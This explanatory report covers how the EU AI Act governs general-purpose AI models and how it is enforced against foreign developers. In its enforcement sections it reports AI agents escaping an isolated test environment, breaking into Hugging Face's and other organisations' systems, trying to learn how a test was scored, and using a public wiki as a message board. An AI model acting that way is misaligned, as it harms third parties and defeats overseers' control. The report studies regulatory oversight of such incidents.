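DeepSeek's R1 probably stayed below the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, yet by Stanford HAI's measure it briefly matched the best American model. Epoch AI's index, however, ranks it lower. DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further, and R1 would have crossed the threshold only if this further training had used about twice as much computing power as V3's original training.

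Training compute also leaves out what happens after training. Reasoning models do better on hard problems partly because they use more computation before they answer, which the threshold does not count. A model can also do more when a company gives it tools, such as a web browser or the ability to run programs. So two companies could start with the same weights, and one could build a much more dangerous agent than the other.

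Training compute does not measure how many people use a model. The Act's definition of systemic risk includes harm that results from a model's reach, and a mediocre chatbot with 200 million European users could do considerable harm by giving bad medical advice. The Commission would have to designate such a model individually.

The threshold can also cover models that no longer need special attention. Llama 3.1 was trained with 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so it remains above the threshold even though far better models now exist. Meta could ask the Commission to remove it from the category, since the Commission accepts that the standard for "most advanced" rises over time.

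The Act requires the Commission to update the threshold when necessary to keep up with better algorithms and hardware. But raising it would exempt efficient new models as well as old ones such as Llama 3.1, and lowering it enough to cover models like DeepSeek-V3 would also bring in many that pose little risk.

Designation works better for efficient models, but it is slower. Somebody has to notice the model and gather the evidence, and the extra duties begin only when the Commission informs the developer of its decision. If the developer has published the weights, people may have downloaded thousands of copies by then.

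Verification is harder when the developer is abroad. Anyone can count the parameters of an open-weight model, but the number of training tokens usually comes from the developer, and the AI Office cannot simply inspect a foreign data centre to check that number.

### What developers have to do

Every developer of a general-purpose model has to prepare technical documentation for the authorities, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Developers of systemic-risk models have further duties:

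| Duty | General-purpose model | Open-source model without systemic risk | Model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Inform companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Appoint an EU representative, if based outside the EU | Yes | No | Yes |
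| Notify the Commission of the model | No | No | Yes |
| Test the model, including with deliberate attacks | No | No | Yes |
| Assess and reduce systemic risks | No | No | Yes |
| Record and report serious incidents | No | No | Yes |
| Protect the model and its hardware from attack | No | No | Yes |

The duty to inform other companies partly addresses the problem that Britain's DSIT illustrated with a biased recruitment tool. If Quantum, the fictional company that made the tool, sold it in the EU, the model's developer would have to explain the model's capabilities and limitations well enough for Quantum to meet its own obligations under the Act. The developer would not have to give the same explanation to the accountancy firm that bought the tool. Smith and colleagues explain that the AI Office can ask for more than Quantum can, including details of the model's design and energy use.

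The Commission expects developers of systemic-risk models to assess risks from the start of the main training run and to continue for as long as the model is on the market. The Act does not specify which tests to run. Developers can follow an approved code of practice or show that they comply in another way.

A developer does not need the Commission's permission before releasing a model, even one with systemic risk. It must do the work the Act requires and give the AI Office evidence of it when asked.

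### How the Act reaches developers abroad

The EU AI Act applies to a developer that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, whether the developer is based in Paris, San Francisco or Beijing. A developer places a model on the market when it first makes the model available in the EU as part of a commercial activity, even if it charges nothing.

The Commission's guidelines cover almost every way of supplying a model: a website, a phone app, an API, a cloud service, a download or a copy installed on a customer's own computers.

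The Commission also considered indirect sales into the EU. Suppose an American developer sells a Canadian software company access to its model, and the company builds the model into an accounting program that it sells in Spain. The model is then on the EU market, and the American developer has to comply, although it never dealt with anyone in Europe.

A developer can avoid being treated as its model's provider in the EU by clearly and unequivocally ruling out any distribution or use of the model there. If a Canadian company sells a program that uses the model in Spain anyway, the Commission treats that company as the model's provider. The company would then have to document how somebody else trained the model, which it probably could not do. Companies outside the EU therefore have a reason to check a developer's terms before they sell to European customers.

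The Act also applies when a company outside the EU runs an AI system and someone uses its output in the EU. If a recruitment firm in India uses an AI system to rank applicants and sends the results to an employer in Lyon, the firm can fall under the Act even if it has never offered the system to anyone in Europe. This rule covers those who provide or deploy AI systems, meaning finished tools such as the recruitment firm's. It does not by itself impose the duties for general-purpose models on the developer of the underlying model.

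If someone in Brazil sends an AI agent to attack a Belgian company, the Act's duties for general-purpose models apply to the model's developer only if the model is also on the EU market. The leading American developers sell their models in Europe, so they would have to test for such risks and reduce them. A developer that stayed out of the EU market would have no such duty, however much damage its model did in the EU.

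#### The authorised representative

A developer outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative in the EU, by written mandate, before placing a model on the EU market. The representative, which can be a person or a company, must check that the developer has prepared the technical documentation and met its other duties. It must also keep a copy of the documentation for ten years and give the AI Office information on request. The AI Office can deal with the representative as well as the developer, or instead of it.

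If the representative has reason to think that the developer is breaking the rules, it must end the mandate and immediately tell the AI Office why. This may alert the Commission to violations, although a representative that depends on the developer's fees has an incentive not to look closely for them.

The representative gives the AI Office a contact and a set of documents within the EU, but the arrangement does not bring the model's weights or the developer's money there. The representative cannot retrain the model, and the tasks listed in the Act do not include paying the developer's fines. South Korea has its own rule on local representatives.

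#### Copyright and training outside the EU

EU copyright law generally lets companies copy works for computer analysis if they can lawfully access them. The owner of a work can opt out by expressly reserving the right, for example with a machine-readable notice on a website. The AI Act requires developers to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including finding and respecting these opt-outs.

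Recital 106, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the Act, extends this duty to any developer that places a model on the EU market, wherever the training took place. An American developer that trained its model entirely in Virginia would have to respect a Munich newspaper's opt-out. The stated aim is to stop developers from gaining a competitive advantage in Europe by training under weaker copyright rules elsewhere.

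A developer could object that copyright is territorial. Copying in Virginia is subject to American law, which has a broad "fair use" defence that EU law lacks. Recitals are also not legally binding on their own. On this view, the duty to have a policy for complying with EU law requires very little when EU law does not apply to the copying.

The Commission could reply that the duty is a condition for selling in the EU and does not make the copying in Virginia illegal. The EU already sets such conditions for other goods, including commodities such as cocoa and coffee, whose access to the European market depends under its deforestation rules on how farmers elsewhere produced them. This reading seems to fit the Act's purpose better, but the objection will remain open until the Court of Justice rules on it.

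Even if the Commission is right, developers may find it difficult to bring existing models into compliance. A developer can stop collecting a newspaper's articles, but it cannot easily remove what a model has learned from them without retraining it.

### Open-source models

The Act exempts developers of open-source models from preparing the two sets of documentation and appointing a representative in the EU, unless the models pose systemic risk. The EU reasons that open-source models encourage research and innovation, and that publishing the weights, design and instructions already gives people much of what the documentation would contain.

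The copyright policy and the training summary remain compulsory because publishing a model's weights reveals little about its training data or whether the developer respected copyright.

Many open-weight models do not qualify as open-source. The licence must let anyone use, modify and redistribute the model free of charge. The Commission would reject a licence that allows only non-commercial use, or one that, like Meta's for Llama 3.1, requires companies with very large numbers of users to seek separate permission. The developer may restrict dangerous uses if the restrictions are proportionate and do not discriminate unfairly. A developer that collects users' personal data in return for access will usually lose the exemption, because the Commission treats this like charging a price.

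Under the exemption, a foreign developer, such as one in China, can publish a capable model without having a representative in the EU if the model's training compute is below 10²⁵ FLOP and its licence is suitable. Europeans can download and use the model, but the AI Office may have nobody in the EU to ask about the copyright policy that the developer must still have. The exemption ends only if the Commission later designates the model as posing a systemic risk.

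### When someone who modifies a model becomes its provider

Companies often fine-tune a model that someone else developed. The Act does not specify when such a company becomes a provider itself, with its own duties. Under a rule the Commission proposed to fill this gap, the company probably becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

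For Llama 3.1, a third of the original training compute is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, enough to train the whole model on another 5.2 trillion tokens. An insurer that fine-tunes Llama on a few thousand old claims will use far less. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet this threshold and expects the number to grow.

If the company cannot find out or estimate how much compute the original model used, it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a systemic-risk model and 3.3 × 10²² FLOP for any other general-purpose model.

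A company that becomes a provider by modifying a model has to document only its own changes and the data it used for them. But if the original model had systemic risk, the new model is presumed to have it too, and the company has to notify the Commission and take on the extra duties. The Commission's reason is that the original developer cannot reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risks.

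The rule protects small businesses from duties they could not fulfil, but a modification that takes little compute can still be dangerous. Someone could remove an open-weight model's safeguards with a small amount of fine-tuning and publish the result. This person would not be a provider under the one-third test. The Commission's broader principle is that a modifier becomes a provider when the changes significantly alter the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and removing safeguards could meet that description. Because the one-third test is only indicative, the Commission could still treat the person as a provider if it could identify them.

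### Models used only inside the company

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI later disclosed that an "internal-only research model" had the largest confirmed role (Andrš, 2026). It is unsettled whether the AI Act covers such models, but Andrš argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that it may, even though the public cannot use them.

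Whether the Act covers unreleased models matters because developers often use their best models themselves before anyone else can. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. In the May 2026 update of his analysis, Pistillo cites an estimate by the research group METR that the best internal models are about two months ahead of the best public ones. Developers also use these models to help build their successors, which could speed up AI development and make it harder for people to oversee.

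If a developer later releases the model in the EU, the duty to assess systemic risks covers the model's whole life, including before release. The dispute is mainly about models that the developer keeps to itself or has not yet decided to release.

The argument that the Act does not cover internal use of a model starts with the Act's wording. The Act applies to an AI system when a company places it on the market or puts it "into service", which includes the company's own use of the system in the EU. For general-purpose models, the same provision mentions only placing them on the market. Most people would not say that a company places a model on the market by letting its own engineers use it. California's SB 53, by contrast, expressly requires large developers to manage catastrophic risks from internal use of their frontier models.

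The Act also excludes models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research and development, as well as research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. According to a recital, the duties also do not apply to a model used only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.

Pistillo's main argument for coverage is that engineers usually use a model as part of an AI system, such as a coding assistant with access to the company's files. Letting staff in the EU use such a system can count as putting it into service. Under the same recital, when a developer builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model counts as placed on the market. The developer would then have duties for the model as well as the system.

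He also considers a broader reading, in which "placing on the market" includes supplying a model for use within the developer's own business. He finds this less persuasive because it would remove most of the difference between "placing on the market" and "putting into service", which the Act defines separately.

The Commission's guidelines cover some internal uses of a model, but not all. They treat a model as placed on the market when a company uses it for internal processes that are essential to providing a product or service to others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. This clearly covers a model that decides which European customers may open an account, but other cases are harder. Google DeepMind's coding agent AlphaEvolve, which is built on Gemini models, has made Google's data centres and AI training more efficient. Google could argue that AlphaEvolve is useful but not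 essential, because Google would provide the same services without it, only at greater cost.

The exclusions for research may not settle whether the Act covers internal use either. A model that helps design the next commercial chatbot and also reviews contracts for the legal department is hard to describe as serving only scientific research. The exclusion for testing and development ends when the company puts the model into service. If internal use counts as putting it into service, the exclusion ends when staff start using the model for ordinary work. Pistillo concludes that the Act could cover internal use unless a model serves solely for scientific research and development, but probably does not cover research and testing before internal use begins.

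Pistillo's main argument works best when a developer's EU staff use the internal system. The link with Europe is much weaker if only engineers in San Francisco use it. He suggests that the rule on output could apply if those engineers share the system's research results with colleagues in an EU office, but that rule covers AI systems rather than models.

The Hugging Face incident shows how hard these provisions would be to apply. It took place during a cybersecurity evaluation, so OpenAI could rely on the exclusion for testing. That exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions", and the models did attack a real company. But the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, to gather data outside a laboratory. OpenAI had intended to keep the models in an isolated environment, so a court might well decide the exclusion still applied.

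## The EU's first enforcement steps against foreign developers

In its first four months of enforcement, the European Commission wrote to more than 30 developers of general-purpose AI models and questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about models that had hacked other organisations. It has not fined either company or ordered changes. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had so far only sent requests for information and was still assessing the replies.

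### From a request for information to a recall

The AI Office normally starts by requesting information. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) explains that the office can require any developer of a general-purpose model to hand over technical documentation, training-data summaries and reports about the model. Under Article 91, as reproduced by the German data protection firm DATUREX, a request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information required, the deadline and the possible fines. A foreign developer's EU representative can answer on its behalf.

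Under the text of Article 101 in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 101 Fines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, the Commission can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently refuses to answer its questions or gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. It could therefore fine a company for withholding its test results even if the tests had found nothing wrong. Without this rule, a developer with something to hide would do best not to answer. Christoph gives a lower maximum fine for this offence, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, but Article 101 sets the same limit for it as for other breaches.

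The Commission can evaluate the model if the documents are not enough, or after a warning from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts who advise the Commission. The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) allows it to demand access to the model's weights, its source code and the computers that host it. Evaluators may get as much access as the developer's own employees, or more. The Commission can also tell the developer to switch off logs that would reveal the evaluators' activity, when this is necessary to keep the evaluation confidential.

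These powers are harder to use abroad. If an American developer keeps its weights in Texas and refuses access, the Commission has to rely on fines and its control of the European market.

The Commission can also order a developer to meet a duty it has neglected or to reduce a particular risk. In the most serious cases, it can restrict the model's availability in the EU, or withdraw or recall the model. Before giving such an order, the Commission may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer offers commitments that would deal with a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and take no further action. Christoph compares this to EU competition cases, in which companies often settle by promising to change their conduct.

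The Commission can act faster when there is an urgent risk of serious harm. After a preliminary finding that a developer has broken the Act, it can keep the model off the market temporarily, even before opening formal proceedings.

The maximum fine is 3% of the developer's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million maximum therefore applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million. Christoph estimates that 3% would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. It has five years from the end of the conduct to decide on a fine.

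### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests, titled "Simple request for information", on 24 August, according to Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm acts as the EU representative of several developers. He says that developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their extra duties. He also says that the office had been very cooperative before August, but now expected every developer to have checked which rules applied to it, prepared its documents and appointed a representative.

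Two days later Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described the requests in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. In the requests about safety and security, the Commission asked how developers stop people, or an AI, from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders, and how they monitor a model's use after release.

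The Commission also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. It chose companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had ignored its informal questions. Euractiv had earlier found that many developers published only a cursory summary or none.

Virkkunen did not name the recipients, but confirmed that they included some developers of the "most advanced" models. She said the Commission had not written to every company because it was already in close contact with some. The requests went mainly to companies outside these informal talks, according to an Agence Europe report cited in KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). In September the Commission would not say whether OpenAI and Anthropic had received any. Receiving a request in August is therefore weak evidence that the Commission suspected a company of anything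 serious, and companies that received none may only have been answering its questions already.

A developer that ignores a simple request does not immediately face a fine. Euractiv explains that the Commission can send a second one and fine the company if it ignores that too. By early December the Commission had not announced any fines or orders arising from the August requests.

The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* describes two ways for the AI Office to get information that developers don't volunteer: a secure tool for whistleblowers who work with developers, and a separate channel for companies that build products on a model and believe its developer has broken the rules. These could be especially useful against foreign developers. For example, an engineer in San Francisco may know that a safety report is false, which an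 official in Brussels would struggle to discover from the report alone.

### The Hugging Face incident as a test

In July 2026, OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test in an environment it had meant to isolate. Two of its models, including its flagship, Sol, exploited a previously unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face's live systems. In *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, Stan (2026) calls this the first documented case of its kind. The research group METR later found that about 700 agents had joined the attack, and that their main aim seemed to be learning how OpenAI was scoring the test.

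On 31 July, EU officials told reporters that OpenAI had privately informed them of the hack before making it public, and that Anthropic had done the same in a separate case (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). Anthropic's models had got into the systems of three other organisations during tests.

The early warning counts in the Act's favour, because the Act requires developers of systemic-risk models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". But the Commission still depends on the developer to notice an incident, recognise that it is serious and report it promptly. In a later case, OpenAI confirmed on 5 September that its agents had used a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz as a message board. The Commission said two days later that it had received an incident report, but would not say when. OpenAI's leaders had known for weeks, according to a report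 by The Next Web that KIberblick cites.

#### What the Commission did next

The Commission's warnings grew stronger over the following months. In July an official said the Commission would see whether it needed to follow up more formally. On 11 September its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. KIberblick notes that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall in public in connection with particular incidents.

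On 9 October, Virkkunen said that the existing rules were adequate for dealing with rogue agents (The News International, *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?*, 2026). The Scientific Panel held a special meeting the same day about models escaping control, according to the European Commission. Virkkunen told the panel that the AI Office's questions covered whether models run in environments they cannot break out of (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026).

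By 14 October the AI Office had sent formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the two summer incidents. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a report by Euronews, says the office had found that the documents the companies provided voluntarily were insufficient.

The Commission asked for more information in November. It wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since, according to a report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

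The incident led to two rounds of questions in four months, and possibly to a formal investigation. The companies may have changed their practices in the meantime, but the Commission has not ordered them to.

#### Whether the Act covers the hack

Lawyers disagree about whether the Commission can punish OpenAI for the hack. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. He thought it "a bit of a stretch" to say that a company puts an agent into service when the agent escapes from a test.

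An unnamed Commission official replied that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the hack affected customers in the EU. Euronews reports that the Commission compares the situation to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

The comparison explains why somebody should have the power to intervene, but does not show that the Act provides it. The Act's exclusion for research and testing contains no wording that ends it when a test goes wrong. The Commission's argument would be stronger if it concerned OpenAI's precautions rather than the location of the victim. Stanciuc reports that people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

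That argument may work better for some models than for others. If OpenAI was already selling Sol in Europe during the test, it would be hard to argue that its duty to manage Sol's systemic risks stopped whenever its engineers tested the model. OpenAI has a better defence for the internal research model that it says played the largest confirmed part, because it had not released that model to anyone.

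OpenAI could also argue that a fine for the hack itself would be retroactive, because the hack took place before the Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models on 2 August. It could not make that argument about a fine for any false answer to the questions it received in October.

American authorities do not have to resolve these questions about the European market. On 14 October, the US Federal Trade Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic legal demands for documents about safety incidents, according to an Axios report that Bot Mutiny cites.

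### The Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice explains in more detail how developers can meet the Act's general duties. Independent experts drafted it with the Commission's support and published it in July 2025. Its transparency and copyright chapters are for all developers of general-purpose models, and its safety and security chapter is for those whose models have systemic risk.

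Signing the Code is voluntary. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it must show in other ways that it complies with the rules on transparency and copyright.

Meta refused to sign any part of the Code, saying in July 2025 that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond what the Act required. The first list of signatories, which the Commission published that August, included no Chinese developers.

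The Commission has said that it will place more trust in companies that sign. Christoph explains that those that do not can expect more requests for information and will have to provide more detail. The Act still applies to companies that refuse, and the maximum fine for breaking it is the same for everyone.

OpenAI and Anthropic had both signed the Code, but both still lost control of models during tests in the summer. If the Commission finds that they followed the Code properly, it may need to revise the Code. If they did not, it will have to decide how much to trust developers' signatures.

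The Code also leaves developers to do most of the checking themselves. Uuk summarises an open letter to EU leaders in which civil society organisations, researchers and members of the European Parliament complained that the most demanding duties rely on developers' own declarations. They called for the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about training compute and test results.

### The EU's leverage and its limits

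The EU's main leverage over foreign developers is its market of about 450 million people. The largest American developers have European customers they do not want to lose. OpenAI and Anthropic also have subsidiaries in Dublin, so the Commission has somewhere to send orders and some prospect of collecting a fine. A Chinese company that publishes a model's weights and has no business in Europe has much less to lose.

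The Commission can fine developers of general-purpose models directly, which also gives the EU an enforcement advantage that it lacks under many of its older laws. National regulators enforce EU data protection law, for example, and critics have accused some of them of lacking resources or applying the rules inconsistently.

The Commission's strongest measure, ordering OpenAI to withdraw a model from Europe, would be a poor remedy for an incident like the Hugging Face hack. OpenAI could still test the model in California, and the model could attack another European company from there. The threat of withdrawal might persuade OpenAI to run its tests more carefully. If it did not, Europeans would lose the product and still face the risk.

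A recall would also be expensive for European businesses that had built the model into their own software. KIberblick advises them to make switching models easy and to try a second supplier or a model they can run themselves. Developers know that the Commission would have to weigh these costs before ordering a recall.

#### Staff

Stan reported that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people shortly before enforcement began. Three days later, McNeil (2026) reported in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* that the AI Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. Earlier in the year, Pisonero Hernández reported that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. These figures count different groups that may overlap, so they cannot be added together.

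Even the highest of these figures is small for the job. The AI Office has to review documents from dozens of developers and, if it uses its full powers, test models that the companies do not fully understand. Britain's AI Security Institute, which has almost no legal powers, has more than 100 technical specialists. According to Christoph, the research organisation Pour Demain recommended that the EU employ at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

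The Commission can hire independent experts to evaluate models, but Christoph warns that few people are qualified to do this for frontier models. Many of the qualified people have worked for the developers. Under its rules, the Commission must consider an expert's contractual links with any developer over at least the previous twelve months, which protects the expert's independence but leaves even fewer people to choose from.

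The EU also has technical help from its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, which by September was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, KIberblick reports. In May the Commission was still negotiating with both companies for access to earlier models, and its talks with Anthropic were at an early stage, according to Sharecast News (2026). ENISA gained its access without any announced order under the AI Act, so developers will sometimes cooperate before the Commission compels them.

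#### Pressure from Washington

A large fine on an American developer could also cause a dispute with the US government. McNeil reports that President Trump was already irritated by the EU's antitrust fines on American technology companies. The US could retaliate with tariffs, which would hurt European industries unrelated to AI.

The Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic despite the pressure, though a fine would test its resolve more than a letter does. US politics has also changed since the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November elections. According to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen saw this as a chance to discuss global AI rules but expected it to take time.

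The Commission's record with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on large online platforms, suggests it will be willing to investigate American companies but slow to fine them. Christoph points out that the Commission opened proceedings against X within months of the law taking effect for the largest platforms, and later against TikTok, Meta and others. None of these cases led to a fine in the first year.

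#### Withholding products from Europe

Developers can respond to European rules by keeping their products out of Europe, as Meta has partly done. The licence for its Llama 4 models, released in April 2025, does not let companies based in the EU use the models directly, although Europeans may use products that other companies build on them. Meta had earlier blamed the unpredictability of European regulation for a similar decision.

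Meta's decision came before the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect, and concerns about data protection law probably influenced it. The decision is therefore better evidence about EU regulation as a whole than about the Act. Meta continued to offer its AI assistant in the EU, which also shows that a developer need not leave the EU entirely.

Most developers release their models in Europe. The Centre for the Governance of AI found that 11% of releases were delayed or never made there. These delays and gaps disadvantage Europeans, but they do not suggest that developers are generally abandoning the market. A recall or a very large fine could change developers' decisions.

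### The Brussels effect

The legal scholar Anu Bradford introduced the term "Brussels effect" for the EU's influence on products and laws outside its borders. A company may find it cheaper to follow the strictest rules everywhere than to make different versions of its product. Other governments may also copy EU laws, as many did with data protection.

Some of the AI Act's duties will probably have such an effect. A developer usually trains one set of weights for the whole world, so improving their security to satisfy the AI Office also protects users in Brazil and Japan. Anyone with an internet connection can read the summary of training data that the developer publishes for the EU.

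Other duties are easier to confine to Europe. A company can add a label or remove a feature only for European users, or release a model in Europe last. Meta's licence distinguishes between European users and others in this way.

There is little direct evidence so far that the Act has changed how models behave outside Europe. Many leading developers have signed a Code that commits them to managing their models' risks, and these commitments are difficult to limit to European users. But seven frontier companies had already published safety policies in 2023 at Britain's request, so it is hard to know how much the Act added. The training-data summaries are a clearer test because the Act specifically requires them, and many developers had not published adequate ones even for Europe by August 2026.

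The investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could produce better evidence. The Commission has asked both companies how they changed their testing and security after the summer's incidents. Better isolation of models during tests would protect organisations everywhere, but it would be hard to tell how much of the improvement was due to the EU rather than to the American investigations, the lawsuits and the companies' own embarrassment.

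The EU is also trying to persuade other governments directly. Virkkunen has said the EU is pursuing global rules through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations because incidents such as the Hugging Face hack often cross borders. *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown in State of the Union* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that von der Leyen said in September the EU would bring AI developers together to discuss how public authorities could help them slow the race to build more powerful models. The Trump administration has not accepted the EU's proposal for a global pact.

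## DeepSeek's app in Italy and South Korea, and the duty to name a local representative

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a chatbot app that reached the top of the American App Store within days. Data-protection authorities in Italy and South Korea soon objected that DeepSeek sent users' data to China, explained little about how it used the data, and had no representative in either country. Italy ordered the company to stop processing the data of people in Italy, but they could still use the chatbot on its website that December. In South Korea, DeepSeek agreed to suspend new downloads, changed several of its practices, and returned the app to the stores by the end of April.

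Both authorities relied on data protection law, not AI law. Data protection law applies to chatbots because users enter information about themselves and other people. South Korea's AI Basic Act and the EU AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models had not yet taken effect.

### Italy's order

The Italian data-protection authority, the Garante, wrote to DeepSeek's companies in Hangzhou and Beijing on 28 January 2025. According to its press release from the same day, *IA* (2025), the Garante asked what personal data DeepSeek collected, from where, for what purpose and on what legal basis, and whether the company stored the data in China. It also asked what information DeepSeek used to train its model and, if this included personal data gathered from websites, how the company informed the people concerned. DeepSeek had 20 days to reply.

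DeepSeek replied the next day. According to the order that followed, the Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), the company said it had not entered the Italian market, did not plan to, and had removed its app from the Italian app stores. It also claimed that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, did not apply to it.

When the Garante checked on 30 January, the app was gone from Apple's and Google's Italian stores, but the website still worked and registered users could log in. The GDPR covers companies outside the EU that offer goods or services to people inside it, and the Garante had no doubt that DeepSeek was doing so.

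DeepSeek's position was weak, but it had some basis. Under the GDPR, the fact that Europeans can open a foreign company's website is not enough to show that the company offers them a service, and DeepSeek later told another Italian authority that it ran no advertising campaigns in Italy. But until that week it had also distributed an app through the Italian stores, which is much better evidence that it wanted Italian users.

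The Garante found that DeepSeek had failed to cooperate, published an inadequate privacy policy in English only, stored data in China without the required safeguards, and not appointed a representative in the EU. It ordered both companies to immediately stop processing the personal data of people in Italy, and opened an investigation. A company that ignores such an order risks administrative fines and a criminal penalty.

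The order bound only the two DeepSeek companies. It did not require Italian internet providers to block the website, so its success depended on a company in China that had just denied that European law applied to it.

#### The website stayed open

DeepSeek had already withdrawn the app when the Garante issued its order, so the test of the order was its effect on the website. The best evidence comes from the AGCM, Italy's competition and consumer authority, which was investigating whether DeepSeek adequately warned users about "hallucinations", the false information that chatbots sometimes make up.

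On 10 December 2025, AGCM officials asked the chatbot "Ciao, come stai?" ("Hi, how are you?"), and it replied in Italian that it was well. AGCM (2025) cited the exchange only to show that a chatbot is not a search engine, but it also indicates that people in Italy could still use DeepSeek more than ten months after the Garante's order. *DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026) reports that the order was still in force in January 2026.

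DeepSeek conceded more to the AGCM than to the Garante, although the AGCM asked for less. It promised to display a permanent notice in Italian that users should check its answers, translate its terms of use into Italian, and work to reduce hallucinations. The AGCM made these promises binding and closed the case without finding a violation. If DeepSeek breaks them, the AGCM can fine it between €10,000 and €10 million.

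DeepSeek agreed to show the Italian terms to anyone with an Italian internet address. It can therefore usually tell when a visitor is in Italy, and could have turned most such visitors away to comply with the Garante's order not to process Italian users' data. It did not, and by the end of 2025 another Italian authority had negotiated better warnings for the same users.

### South Korea's negotiated suspension

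DeepSeek launched its app in South Korea on 15 January 2025. The country's data-protection regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC), sent questions to the company on 31 January. It had to use email because DeepSeek had no representative in the country. It also sought cooperation through diplomatic channels, according to Asia Business Daily's *PIPC Raises Security Concerns Over DeepSeek... Official Inquiry Sent to Chinese Headquarters*.

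The PIPC soon found that DeepSeek was sending what users typed to Beijing Volcano Engine Technology, a cloud company affiliated with TikTok's owner, ByteDance. It recommended that DeepSeek suspend the service while it dealt with the problems. Fortune (2025) reports that DeepSeek agreed and acknowledged that it had not given enough thought to South Korean privacy law.

The app became unavailable in South Korean app stores on 15 February. People who had already installed it could keep using it, and the website stayed open. Nam Seok, the PIPC's head of investigations, later said that DeepSeek had suspended downloads voluntarily, without an order from the PIPC, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Sanctioned by PIPC for Unauthorized Overseas Transfer of Data*.

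DeepSeek then made a series of changes while the investigation continued:

| Date in 2025 | What DeepSeek did |
|---|---|
| 15 February | Suspended new downloads |
| 17 March | Let users refuse to have their prompts used for training |
| 28 March | Submitted a privacy policy in Korean |
| 10 April | Stopped sending users' prompts to Volcano |
| 28 April | Returned the app to the stores |

Asia Business Daily reports that the transfers of prompts stopped on 10 March, but Korea JoongAng Daily's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* (2025) and Christakis and Raj give 10 April. DeepSeek also introduced an age check, fixed several security flaws and deleted a statement that it collected users' typing rhythms. It said it had never collected this information and had written the statement before deciding what the service would record.

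On 24 April, the PIPC reported that DeepSeek had sent South Korean users' data, without their consent, to four companies in China and the United States. Radio Free Asia's *China’s DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025) says about 1.5 million people may have been affected. The PIPC told DeepSeek to delete the prompts it had sent to Volcano, establish a legal basis for sending data abroad and publish its privacy policy in Korean.

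These instructions were "corrective recommendations", which a company can refuse. If it accepts them within ten days, they have the force of an official order, and the company must report on its progress within 60 days. The procedure is useful for dealing with a foreign company that has no local office, because the regulator can get a binding order without first having to prove jurisdiction.

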